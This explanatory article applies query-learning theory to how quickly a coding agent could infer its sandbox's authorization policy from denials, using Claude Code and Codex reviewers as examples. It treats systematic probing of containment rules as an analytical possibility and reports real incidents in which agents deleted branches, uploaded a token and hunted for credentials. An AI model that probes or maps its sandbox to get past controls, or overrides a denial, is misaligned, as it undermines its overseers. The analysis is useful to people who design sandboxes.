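# How quickly an AI agent can learn its sandbox's rules from denials

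## What an agent learns when its sandbox says no

A coding agent is a program in which a language model does a software task by running commands on a computer, reading the output and choosing the next command. The model makes mistakes, and the files and web pages it reads may contain hostile instructions, so people who deploy these agents often put them in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network hosts and privileges the agent can access. The authorization policy is the set of rules that determines whether each possible request is allowed. When the policy blocks a request, the agent gets a denial, which consists of the refusal and any message that comes with it.

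Suppose an agent building a program needs a library. It requests the file from a web host and gets back only "403", the code that web servers and proxies return for a forbidden request. It then downloads the library from another host, and the build continues. Nobody has shown the agent the network rules, but it has learned that the first host is probably off limits and the second is open. With enough answers like these, it could work out the rules themselves. The number of requests this takes matters to anyone who sets an agent's permissions, because keeping a policy secret helps very little if an agent can learn it in twenty requests, but might help a lot if learning it takes a million.

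That example is invented, but the situation is common. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents under restrictions that nobody had described to them, so the agents could learn of each limit only when a command failed. Some agents retried, some looked for another route and some gave up.

### The agent loop and what a sandbox restricts

Agents of this kind all run the same loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command. A program called the harness tries to carry it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model reads the result and proposes another action, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of time. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes this split for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the model runs in the cloud and sends commands to a harness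 on the developer's laptop to run.

The model receives a denial as text, just as it receives compiler errors and test output, and can use it in the same way. A request is a probe when considered for what its answer reveals, whether or not the agent meant to test the rules. For example, an agent that is only trying to download a library also probes the network rules.

Sandboxes mostly restrict three things: the network, the file system and privileges (whether a process may act as an administrator). Davidovich and colleagues set each one separately to open, restricted or locked. Under their strictest setting, an agent can reach only the hosts on a list of permitted ones (an allowlist). It can write only to a small set of folders, and it runs as an ordinary user with no way to regain administrator rights. Any process the agent starts inherits the same limits.

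The defaults in commercial products are looser and less uniform. According to Wiesen, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine and write inside the folder where the user started it, but it has no internet access unless the user grants it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a comparable sandbox, which is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, shell commands inside the sandbox can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read most of the machine, including files that hold credentials. Network connections go through a proxy that checks each host against an allowlist, which starts empty.

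The Claude Code sandbox covers only shell commands. Separate permission rules govern the built-in tools that read files and fetch web pages, so one agent works under two sets of rules. The agent can learn little from a denied shell command about what the file tool may do. Anyone describing the policy has to specify which tool makes each request.

### Fixed rules and reviewer models

UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, divide the subject into two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? The operating system controls what the agent can touch by applying a fixed rule. The result doesn't depend on why the agent wants a file or how many times it tries.

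Agents used to ask a person for permission, which worked badly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Both companies now offer a second model that reviews requests instead of the person.

Codex requires approval only for actions that need to cross the sandbox boundary. By default, as OpenAI's documentation explains, the user gives that approval, but the user can delegate the decision to a reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent reads the exact request and a compact transcript of the session, including tool outputs. It considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. Most actions never reach the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,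 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer.

Claude Code's reviewer, a model that Anthropic calls the classifier, has a wider job. In late 2026, interactive sessions start in "auto mode" by default. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, auto mode first applies explicit rules that allow an action, deny it or require asking the user. It then allows read-only actions and edits in the working folder, with a few exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier include the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but no tool outputs. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision.

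An agent can learn a fixed rule much more easily than it can learn how a reviewer decides. A host is either on the allowlist or not, but a reviewer judges each request within a conversation, so the same command can pass in one session and fail in another. For example, Claude Code's classifier blocks a force push (a command that overwrites the shared history of a code project) by default, but allows it if the user has named both the action and the branch. An agent that sees a force push succeed has therefore learned as much about that user's instructions as about any general rule.

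Reviewers also tend to explain their denials. Claude Code usually names the rule that the classifier matched, and Codex returns the reviewer's rationale with an instruction not to seek the same outcome through a workaround.

### A policy as a function

In the abstract, a policy is a function *f* that assigns permit or deny to each request *x* in *X*, the set of all requests an agent could make. The agent does not know *f*, but it can find *f*(*x*) for any single *x* by making that request.

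Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considers a learner that must identify an unknown set from a list of candidate sets by asking questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the set contains a given item. In an equivalence query, it guesses the entire set, and the answer is either yes or a counterexample, which is an item that is in the guessed set or the true set but not both.

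Angluin uses poker to illustrate the two kinds of query. The unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner shows two hands and asks whether the first wins. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a general rule, for instance that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value, and is given a pair of hands that breaks it.

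An attempted action is a membership query on the set of permitted requests. The agent submits one request and gets back one bit, which tells it whether that request is permitted. A sandbox of the kind described above has no counterpart to the equivalence query, since an agent cannot submit a description of the whole policy and get back its first error. The best it can do is act on its guess about the policy until a result contradicts it.

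The policy class is the set of policies that the learner considers possible before it asks any questions. Exact learning means asking until only one policy in the class fits all the answers. The query count is the number of questions this takes, in the worst case unless stated otherwise.

A toy policy covers four requests: downloading from the package registry, downloading from a file-sharing site, writing to the project folder, and writing to a system folder. It permits the registry download and the project folder write, and denies the other two. Each request could be permitted or denied, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. An agent that rules none of them out in advance has a query count of 4, because after any three answers two policies still fit, and they differ on the one request it has not tried.

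Prior knowledge can lower the query count. If the agent knows that the policy permits exactly one of the four requests, the class shrinks to 4 policies and the query count falls to 3, because three denials in a row leave a single candidate. If it instead assumes that the policy treats the two downloads alike and the two writes alike, the class also has 4 policies, but the agent needs only 2 queries, one download and one write. The query count therefore depends on more than the size of the class.

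Prior knowledge can also be wrong. If the agent that expects matching answers tries the registry and the project folder, both requests succeed, and it concludes that the policy permits everything, even though the policy blocks the file-sharing site and the system folder. An equivalence query would have exposed the mistake at once. Angluin's framework avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can describe the true set, but an agent in a sandbox has only its expectations about how administrators write rules.

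### Three things an agent might want to know

The number of requests it takes to learn the policy depends heavily on how much the agent needs to know. An auditor, or an attacker who wants a map, needs the whole policy, meaning the value of *f* for every request. An agent planning its work can manage with an approximate version that is right about most of the requests it expects to make. An agent in the middle of a task usually needs only one permitted request that serves its purpose, such as a request to any open host that carries the library.

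Two hypothetical network policies over 1,000 hosts show how much these goals can differ. Under the single-host policy, the agent knows that exactly one host is open, but not which one. Under the coin-toss policy, an independent coin toss determines whether each host is open. For its purpose, the agent needs any one open host, while the approximate goal is to classify 95% of the hosts correctly.

| Goal | Single-host policy | Coin-toss policy |
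|---|---|---|
| Know the whole policy | 999 requests at worst | 1,000 requests |
| Classify 95% of hosts correctly | 0 requests | about 900 requests |
| Reach one open host | about 500 on average, 1,000 at worst | 2 on average |

The zero comes from guessing that every host is closed, which is wrong for one host in a thousand. Under the coin-toss policy, the agent has to ask about 900 hosts and guess the other 100, getting half of those right on average.

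These two policies take equal effort to reconstruct in full, but an agent that only needs one way out to the network has to make about 250 times as many requests on average under the single-host policy. The number of queries needed to reconstruct a policy is therefore the right measure of how well it resists being copied, but a poor measure of how well it protects against a single bad request.

Angluin takes a precise definition of the approximate goal from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Requests arrive at random from some fixed distribution, and the learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its guess is wrong on at most a share ε of requests drawn from that distribution. Angluin shows that a batch of random examples can then replace an equivalence query. A guess that is wrong on more than a share ε of requests passes *q* random checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^*q*.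 If ε and δ are both 5%, 59 checks are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

That calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible requests. An agent with a decent guess can confirm it in about sixty requests whether the network has a thousand hosts or a billion. But the agent needs a guess to test, and under the coin-toss policy it has none worth testing until it has asked about most of the hosts. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are drawn independently from the same mix of requests the agent will make later. A real agent's requests depend on the stage of its task, so sixty successes in a row while editing a web page are weak evidence about what will happen when it tries to deploy the page.

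### Where real sandboxes depart from the picture

The function *f* is supposed to stay fixed while the agent queries it, but policies in use often change. If a Claude Code user says "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes, but the product doesn't store it as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, and Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost when the program condenses a long session and drops the message that stated it. Approvals normally cover only one action, so the next similar action is blocked again. Codex lets a user override a denial for one retry of the exact same action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

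A more faithful model of the policy is *f*(*x*, *c*), where *c* is the context the decision depends on. For a fixed allowlist, *c* hardly matters until somebody edits the list. For a reviewer, *c* includes most of the conversation, so the set of possible inputs is enormous and the agent can rarely test the same one twice.

Reviewers may also give inconsistent answers. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. An early version of Anthropic's classifier, measured in March 2026, wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorized. These error rates don't measure inconsistency, since a reviewer could make the same mistake every time. An agent could learn a consistent mistake as easily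 as a correct rule, but if the answers were inconsistent, it would have to repeat its requests or remain uncertain.

Some refusals do not reflect a decision about the request. Claude Code denies an action when it sends the action to a server for review and receives no verdict. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The "403" in the opening example may likewise have come from the web host rather than the sandbox, in which case the agent learned nothing about its sandbox.

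The most serious difference is that an agent's attempts can have real effects. Angluin's learner can ask whether an item belongs to a set without changing anything, but an agent that tests whether it may delete a code branch will have deleted the branch if the sandbox allows it. Anthropic's internal incident log includes agents that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a production database. In another case, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking anyone. It was looking for one request that would work, not trying to learn the whole policy. A query count would include such a success as one query, the same as a harmless denial.

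## The least number of requests any agent needs

However clever an agent is, simple counting limits how quickly it can learn a policy. Take a policy class *C* that contains |*C*| policies, and a sandbox that answers every request with a bare yes or no. Each request splits the remaining candidates into those that would permit it and those that would deny it. At least half of the candidates fall on one side, and in the worst case the true policy is among them, so the agent cannot count on any answer to eliminate more than half. After *q* answers, |*C*|/2^*q* or more candidates may remain. The agent knows the policy only when one is left, so for some policy in the class it needs

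*q* ≥ log₂|*C*|

requests. With 1,024 candidates the minimum is 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. After nine answers, an agent could still have two policies that fit everything it has seen.

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) states this bound for a learner with unlimited computing power that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Choosing questions at random barely helps, because a randomized learner that only has to be right three times out of four still needs at least log₂|*C*| − 1 queries.

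An agent can also stop early and guess. There are 2^*q* possible sequences of *q* answers, and the agent can make only one guess per sequence, so it can guess correctly for at most 2^*q* policies. If the 1,024 candidates are equally likely, seven requests give it at best a 12.5% chance (128 in 1,024) of guessing correctly. Each further request can at most double that chance.

The class of policies is largest when the agent rules nothing out. Suppose *n* yes-or-no attributes describe each request, such as whether it writes to disk and whether it uses the network. There are 2^*n* possible requests and 2^(2^*n*) possible policies. The base-2 logarithm of the number of policies is 2^*n*, so the agent has to make every possible request once. The toy policy with four requests was the case *n* = 2. Ten attributes require 1,024 requests, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion.

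### When the minimum is out of reach

An agent can learn any policy by asking about every request, so in that largest class the minimum equals the true query count. In smaller classes the two can differ widely. The single-host policy over 1,000 hosts has 1,000 candidates, which gives a minimum of 10, but the query count is 999. Each request separates only one host from the others, so no request splits the candidates evenly.

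*How Many Queries Are Needed to Learn One Bit of Information?* studies how many queries it takes to rule out half of the remaining candidates. For the single-host policy, it takes 500 in the worst case.

Bshouty's survey includes a second lower bound that accounts for such cases. For any pattern of answers, even one that no policy in the class would produce, there is a smallest set of requests on which at most one policy matches the pattern. The extended teaching dimension, *d*, is the size of that set for the worst pattern, the one that requires the largest set. The query count is at least *d* and at most 2*d* log₂|*C*| / log₂ *d*. For the single-host policy, the worst pattern is a denial for every host. It takes 999 denials to leave one candidate, so *d* = 999 and the query count is between 999 and about 2,000.

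Equivalence queries, which a sandbox does not offer, would remove the difficulty. Angluin describes a learner that proposes a rule that decides each case as most of the remaining candidates would. Any counterexample eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so about log₂|*C*| queries are enough.

### How much one answer is worth

A bit is the information in an answer that was equally likely to be yes or no. Most requests are not that evenly balanced. If the agent thinks the policy will permit a request with probability *p*, the answer carries on average

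*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is the binary entropy, a case of the measure of information from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For a request that the agent expects to succeed 1% of the time, the first term is 0.066 and the second is 0.014, so the answer is worth about 0.08 bits. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely policies takes ten bits. If every request had odds this poor, collecting them would take about 124 requests on average instead of ten.

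The average conceals a large difference between the two answers:

| Expected chance of success | Bits from a denial | Bits from a success | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.014 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 10 | 0.011 |

An allowlist blocks nearly every host on the internet, so an agent that tries hosts at random expects to fail. If each request has a 1% chance of success, the agent needs about 69 denials to gain one bit of information.

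A denial during ordinary work can carry more than one bit of information, because an agent doing a task mostly tries things it expects to work. If the agent was 90% sure a request would succeed, a denial carries 3.3 bits. Such denials are rare if the agent's expectations are accurate, and the average information per request, counting both approvals and denials, never exceeds one bit.

An agent learns nothing by repeating a request against a fixed rule, since it already knows the answer. If a reviewer model decides and its answers vary, a repeat could provide some information. But part of each answer is then noise, so the agent learns less about the policy from each one than the formula suggests.

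### What a message adds

So far the sandbox has answered only yes or no. If the agent can distinguish *k* answers, each request splits the candidates into *k* groups, and the largest group holds at least 1/*k* of them. Each answer carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so the minimum number of requests falls to log₂|*C*| / log₂ *k*. For 1,024 candidates, four distinguishable answers reduce the minimum from ten requests to five, and 32 reduce it to two.

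The thesis *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the same limit for programs that handle secrets. A program's output can leak at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, and it leaks that much only if the secret fully determines the output and all outputs are equally likely. Sandbox answers are rarely equally likely, so log₂ *k* usually overstates how much an agent learns from each one.

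Even so, explaining a denial can give the agent much more information. Suppose a policy has 50 rules that could block a request, the agent is 99% sure of a denial, and it considers each rule equally likely to be the cause. A denial with no explanation carries 0.014 bits. Naming the rule adds log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits, so the explained denial carries about 390 times as much information.

Angluin gives an extreme example in which the hidden set contains a single string of *n* binary digits. A learner that uses membership, equivalence, subset and disjointness queries needs 2^*n* − 1 of them in the worst case, which is 1,023 for ten digits. In a superset query, the learner proposes a set and asks whether it contains the whole hidden set. If it doesn't, the learner receives an item from the hidden set that the proposal left out. Here the hidden set has only one item, so that counterexample identifies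 the whole set. Similarly, under the single-host policy, the agent needs one request instead of 999 if the denial message includes the name of the one open host.

When a reviewer writes its reasons in free text, so many messages are possible that log₂ *k* hardly limits what one answer can reveal. The policy class still limits what all the answers can reveal together. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries (2015)* shows that this total is at most log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of groups of secrets that queries can tell apart, so eight groups give at most three bits. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not raise that limit, but it can make the sequence of queries much shorter.

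The count of distinguishable answers has to include the wording of the denial, along with status codes and delays if they vary with the rule that caused it. The count also has to include the content that a successful request returns, because an agent that can read the file holding the allowlist learns the whole list in one request.

The exact amount an agent could learn from a given number of requests is harder to calculate than these limits. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), Köpf and Basin found an algorithm that computes the maximum for one model of repeated queries, but only by exhaustive search. Boreale and Pampaloni showed that a related version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An administrator can quickly calculate a lower bound on the number of requests for a large policy class, but perhaps not the exact number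 needed.

### Prior knowledge and published defaults

Agents rarely start out thinking that all candidates are equally likely. If an agent gives the *i*-th policy probability *pᵢ*, the entropy of its beliefs is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

If those probabilities are accurate, the agent needs at least *H* yes-or-no answers on average. *H* equals log₂|*C*| when all candidates are equally likely and is smaller otherwise.

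The game Twenty Questions is the standard illustration. A player who may ask any yes-or-no question can identify the object in fewer than *H* + 1 questions on average. The best strategy comes from a Huffman code, which repeatedly groups the two least likely candidates, so that the most likely ones need the fewest questions. Gill and Wu (2010) proved in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* that the average stays between *H* and *H* + 1 even when the player must finish by naming the object and hearing "yes".

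An agent can only ask questions that it can pose as actual requests, and how much this matters depends on which requests exist. *Twenty (simple) questions (2016)* shows that a player looking for a number between 1 and *n* needs only questions of the form "is it less than *c*?" and "is it *c*?" to keep the average to at most *H* + 1. Matching the best strategy for every possible set of beliefs requires having roughly 1.25^*n* different questions available, which is billions for 100 candidates. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, extended that result to questions with more than two answers. *H* is therefore a safe minimum for an agent, but the requests available may not let it achieve an average of *H* + 1.

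Published defaults make *H* small. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four network levels for Claude Code's cloud sessions: no access, a published list of trusted domains (the default), any domain, or a custom list. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the internet is off by default in Codex's cloud version. A user who turns it on can start from an empty list, a published list of 71 domains or unrestricted access, and can also block the request types that normally send data. *Internet Access* describes three preset levels for Kiro, another coding agent. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* publishes the policy its OpenShell sandbox applies when the user supplies none.

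An agent that thinks any subset of the 71 domains on the list might be open faces 2⁷¹ candidates and needs 71 requests. If it knows that either the whole list is open or none of it is, it needs only one.

An invented product with five default profiles shows how this works with more choices:

1. No network access.
2. Downloads from listed package registries.
3. Downloads from and uploads to those registries.
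4. Downloads from any host.
5. Downloads from and uploads to any host.

If the five profiles are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The agent first tries a download from an unlisted host. If that works, only profiles 4 and 5 remain, and one upload distinguishes them. If it fails, the agent tries an upload to a listed registry. If the upload works, the sandbox has profile 3. Otherwise, a download from the registry distinguishes profiles 1 and 2. Three profiles take two requests and two take three, for an average of 2.4.

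Now suppose the agent knows that 80% of users keep profile 1 and that the other four profiles account for 5% each. The entropy falls to 1.12 bits, and it makes sense to start with a download from a listed registry instead. That request fails only under profile 1, so in 80% of cases the agent has identified the profile after one request. The other profiles take three requests in total, so the average is 1.4.

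These figures may not hold for custom policies. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the network policy that the company uses for its own Codex agents. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. An agent that considered only the published presets would be searching the wrong class of policies.

A small change to a default can greatly increase the number of requests an agent needs to learn the rules exactly. Suppose an administrator chooses profile 3 and adds one of 1,000 possible private hosts. An agent that doesn't consider this possibility identifies profile 3 in two requests and stops, with no sign that it has missed anything. If the agent does consider it, finding the extra host may take 999 more requests, because the problem is now the same as learning the single-host policy. But after the first two requests, the agent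 was already right about 99.9% of those 1,000 hosts, which may be enough for its task.

### How capability helps

A more capable agent can choose its requests better, but this saves little in the five-profile example. Eliminating the profiles one at a time takes four requests at worst, compared with three for the best order. Knowing that there are only five profiles saves far more requests. An agent that thought each of the 71 listed domains might be open or closed independently would need 71 requests just to learn which downloads work.

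Capability therefore matters mainly because it improves the agent's guesses about the policy class. A model that has seen a product's documentation, in training or on the web, may recognize the product and expect its usual settings. A model that knows how administrators tend to write rules can give unusual policies less weight. This knowledge saves requests as long as it is accurate.

Once the policy class and its probabilities are fixed, a more intelligent agent cannot get the average number of requests below *H*. For example, the coin-toss policy contains 1,000 bits because its 1,000 tosses are independent, and reasoning about administrators doesn't help predict them. With bare yes-or-no answers, even the strongest possible model needs 1,000 requests to learn that policy exactly, as many as a short script that tries every host in turn.

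## Policies that can be learned in few requests

The coin-toss policy takes 1,000 requests to learn because the answer for one host reveals nothing about the others. Administrators usually write rules with more structure, such as a size limit or a list of conditions. With such rules, one answer can reveal the outcome of many other requests, so the agent can learn the policy in few requests even when millions are possible.

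The agent can learn a policy in so few requests only if it already knows the form of the rule, though not its details. The sandbox must also respond consistently, and the agent must be able to make any request the method requires.

### Limits on a scale

Suppose every request has a size from 1 to *N*, and the policy permits every size up to some cutoff. The agent first tries a size in the middle. If the request succeeds, the cutoff is at that size or above it. If the request is denied, the cutoff is below it. Either way, the agent rules out about half of the possible cutoffs, then repeats the step on the rest.

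With 15 sizes there are 16 possible cutoffs, counting the one that permits nothing, and four requests are enough. If the cutoff is 9, the agent tries 8 (permitted), 12 (denied), 10 (denied) and 9 (permitted). In general, this binary search takes log₂(*N* + 1) requests, rounded up, which is 20 for a scale of a million values. Doubling the length of the scale adds one request. The search matches the log₂|*C*| minimum, so no method can do better in the worst case.

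An agent that needs to know the cutoff only to within 1% of the scale can stop after seven requests, however fine the scale is, because seven halvings leave 1/128 of it.

Some policies also set a lower limit. If the agent already knows one permitted value, it can search above and below that value separately, which takes at most 39 requests for a million values. Separate limits on several scales can also be learned in few requests. Three scales of a million values each allow 10¹⁸ possible requests. But if the agent knows that a request with the lowest value on all three scales is permitted, it can find all three cutoffs in 60 requests by searching one scale at a time while holding the other two at their lowest values.

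Binary search gives no sign of error when it misses an exception to the rule. Suppose the policy denies a single value far below the cutoff. The search tries only 20 of the million values, so it will almost certainly miss that one.

### Rules that require everything on a list

A yes-or-no attribute is a scale with only two values, absent and present. Suppose *n* such attributes describe each request, and the policy permits a request if all the required attributes are present, regardless of which others are. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction.

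The agent starts from a request that it knows the policy permits and removes one attribute. If the new request succeeds, the policy doesn't require that attribute, and the agent leaves it out from then on. If the request fails, the attribute is required, and the agent puts it back. After trying each attribute once, the agent knows the whole rule. A request with 20 attributes therefore takes 20 tests, although there are about a million possible combinations of attributes. No method can guarantee fewer than *n* tests for *n* attributes, because there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible lists of requirements and each test only succeeds or fails.

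The agent has fewer attributes to test if it starts from a successful request that contained few of them. If a request succeeded with only 8 of the 20 attributes present, the other 12 cannot be required, so only those 8 remain. Any request that succeeded during ordinary work can serve as the starting point.

A request with every attribute present always satisfies a rule of this kind, but the agent may be unable to make that request because two attributes exclude each other or one is outside its control. Some policies also require certain attributes to be absent, and then no request is certain to succeed. Once it has a permitted request, the agent can still learn such a rule in *n* more requests by reversing one attribute at a time, but finding that first permitted request may take far longer.

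If the policy requires only a few of many attributes, the agent can test them in groups. Bshouty traces this idea to Robert Dorfman, who in 1943 considered how to screen American military recruits for syphilis without testing each man separately. A laboratory can mix blood samples from several recruits and test the mixture, and one negative result clears all of them. Similarly, an agent can remove many attributes from a request at once. If the request still succeeds, none of them was required. If it fails, at least one was, and the agent can find one by binary search within the group.

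If a rule requires at most *d* of *n* attributes, learning it takes on the order of *d* log *n* requests. Bshouty states this for rules that permit a request if any one of the listed attributes is present, and the same argument works with the answers reversed for rules that require all the listed attributes. When at most three of 1,000 attributes are required, group testing takes at most 33 requests, instead of the 1,000 needed to test each attribute separately. This is close to the minimum of 28 given by a counting argument.

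### Rules with alternative combinations

Many policies offer more than one way to qualify. Such a policy permits any request that contains all the attributes in at least one of *m* combinations. Computer scientists call this a monotone formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). "Monotone" means that adding an attribute to a permitted request never causes a denial.

Angluin gives an algorithm that learns these rules using membership and equivalence queries. The learner first guesses that the policy denies everything and submits this guess as an equivalence query. If the guess is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample, which must be a request that the policy permits and the guess would deny. It then removes attributes from that request one at a time, as with a conjunction, until it can remove no more without causing a denial. The remaining attributes form one of the *m* combinations, which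 the learner adds to its guess before submitting the new guess.

Take six attributes, *a* to *f*, and the rule "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d* and *e*)". Suppose the first counterexample has all six attributes present, and the second has *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*. The learner makes these membership queries:

| Counterexample | Attributes in the request | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *b, c, d, e, f* | Permitted | Drop *a* |
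| First | *c, d, e, f* | Permitted | Drop *b* |
| First | *d, e, f* | Denied | Keep *c* |
| First | *c, e, f* | Denied | Keep *d* |
| First | *c, d, f* | Denied | Keep *e* |
| First | *c, d, e* | Permitted | Drop *f* |
| Second | *b, d, f* | Denied | Keep *a* |
| Second | *a, d, f* | Denied | Keep *b* |
| Second | *a, b, f* | Permitted | Drop *d* |
| Second | *a, b* | Permitted | Drop *f* |

After the first six membership queries, the guess is "*c* and *d* and *e*". The last four add "*a* and *b*", and a third equivalence query confirms that the guess is right. In total, the learner uses ten membership queries and three equivalence queries.

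The learner needs to test each attribute only once per counterexample. Because the rule is monotone, if removing *c* causes a denial, removing it from an even smaller request would cause one too. Each combination therefore takes at most *n* membership queries and one equivalence query, and a final equivalence query confirms the result. Learning *m* combinations takes at most *mn* membership queries and *m* + 1 equivalence queries, or 100 and 6 for five combinations over 20 attributes.

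Without counterexamples, a learner can need many more queries. Angluin proved this with a class of policies that, for 20 attributes, divides the attributes into ten pairs. Each policy permits any request that contains both members of some pair. It also permits one secret combination of one attribute from each pair. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible secret combinations, and each membership query can rule out at most one. A learner without counterexamples needs 1,023 queries in the worst case, even if it knows the pairs and can ask whether a complete guess is right. With counterexamples, the general algorithm needs at most 220 membership queries and 12 equivalence queries. A learner that already knows the pairs could guess that they are the whole rule, and the counterexample would be the secret combination.

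An agent gets this kind of counterexample only when the sandbox allows a request that the agent expected it to deny. If the rule is monotone, the guess in Angluin's algorithm never permits anything that the policy denies. Requests that the guess permits will therefore all succeed, and the agent can find the remaining allowed combinations only by trying requests that it expects the sandbox to deny.

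### Patterns in paths and names

Rules about paths and names usually depend on the text itself, such as how it begins or ends. A finite automaton can express many of these rules. This simple machine reads text one character at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the text according to the state it ends in. The rule "permit names that begin with *ab*" needs four states: nothing read yet, *a* read so far, *ab* found, and a wrong beginning. No finite automaton can express a rule that permits only names made of any number of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, because it would need an unlimited number of states to keep count.

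In 1987 Angluin published an algorithm called L\*, which learns any rule that a finite automaton can express. The learner can't observe the states directly, so it infers them by adding the same ending to different beginnings and comparing the results. In the example, the beginnings *a* and *b* must lead to different states, because adding the ending *b* gives *ab*, which the policy permits, and *bb*, which it denies. The learner treats two beginnings as leading to the same state until it finds an ending for which the results differ.

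The learner keeps adding beginnings until each one, extended by any single character, behaves like one already on the list. It then has a complete automaton, which it submits as an equivalence query. If the automaton is wrong, the counterexample reveals at least one new state. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explains that the learner can find that state by a binary search along the counterexample. For a counterexample of 1,000 characters, the search takes about ten membership queries.

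For an automaton with *s* states, an alphabet of *k* characters and counterexamples of at most *L* characters, the course notes give these upper bounds:

- *s* equivalence queries
- *s*²(1 + *k*) + *s* log₂ *L* membership queries

With 20 states, a two-character alphabet and counterexamples of up to 20 characters, the bound is 20 equivalence queries and about 1,300 membership queries. A realistic alphabet of 40 characters raises the bound on membership queries to about 16,500. This is many more than a conjunction needs, but it grows only with the square of the number of states, while the number of possible names grows exponentially with their length.

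The bound again relies on counterexamples. If the single hidden string in Angluin's earlier example has 20 characters, each *a* or *b*, an automaton with 22 states can express the rule, so L\* needs at most about 1,560 membership queries and 22 equivalence queries. By Angluin's lower bound, a learner without counterexamples needs 1,048,575 queries in the worst case. The policy permits only the hidden string, so the first permitted counterexample would be that string.

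More informative refusals can also reduce the number of queries. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) studied parsers, programs that check whether text follows a required format. Many parsers stop at the first character that makes the text impossible to complete, so a learner can distinguish unfinished text from text that no ending could make valid. The researchers modified L\* to use this distinction and proved that the new version always needs fewer queries if the format has some beginnings that cannot be completed, as most practical formats do. A sandbox would give an agent similar help if its denials distinguished a folder that contains nothing permitted from a path that is only incomplete.

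### Sampling in place of equivalence queries

Sandboxes cannot answer equivalence queries, and Fernando and colleagues note that hardly any practical system can. Angluin's substitute is to test each guess on a batch of randomly chosen requests. If the guess differs from the policy on one of them, that request is the counterexample. If they match on the whole batch, the learner accepts the guess and stops.

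As explained earlier, 59 random checks are enough to test a single guess if both the permitted error and the risk of failure are 5%. A learner that tests several guesses needs larger batches, because each test is another chance to accept a bad guess by luck. Angluin therefore divides the total risk δ among the tests, with δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. These add up to no more than δ, however many tests there are. For a permitted error of ε, the chance that a bad guess passes *q* checks is at most (1 − ε)^*q*, which is less than *e*^(−ε*q*). Setting that equal to δ/2^*i* gives the size of the batch for the *i*-th guess:

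*qᵢ* = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2), rounded up.

With ε = δ = 5%, the first batch has 20 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 73.8 requests, rounded up to 74. The second has 88, the third 102, and each later batch about 14 more than the one before. For five combinations over 20 attributes, the learner may need six batches totaling 654 requests, plus 100 membership queries. That makes 754 requests at most, compared with about a million to try every combination. The learner may need far fewer, since it can abandon a batch as soon as it finds a counterexample.

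In some versions of the formula, including the one in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015), δ is the desired confidence instead of the risk of failure, so the logarithm contains 1/(1 − δ). A reader who sets δ to 0.05 in that version gets a first batch of 15 requests, which is far too small for 95% confidence.

Sampling is wasteful when there are few possible requests. In the six-attribute example, the three batches could take 264 requests, but only 64 different requests are possible, so the learner would do better to try them all.

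In Angluin's framework, a source supplies random examples together with the right answers. An agent in a sandbox has to choose and make each sampled request itself, so every check adds to the number of requests.

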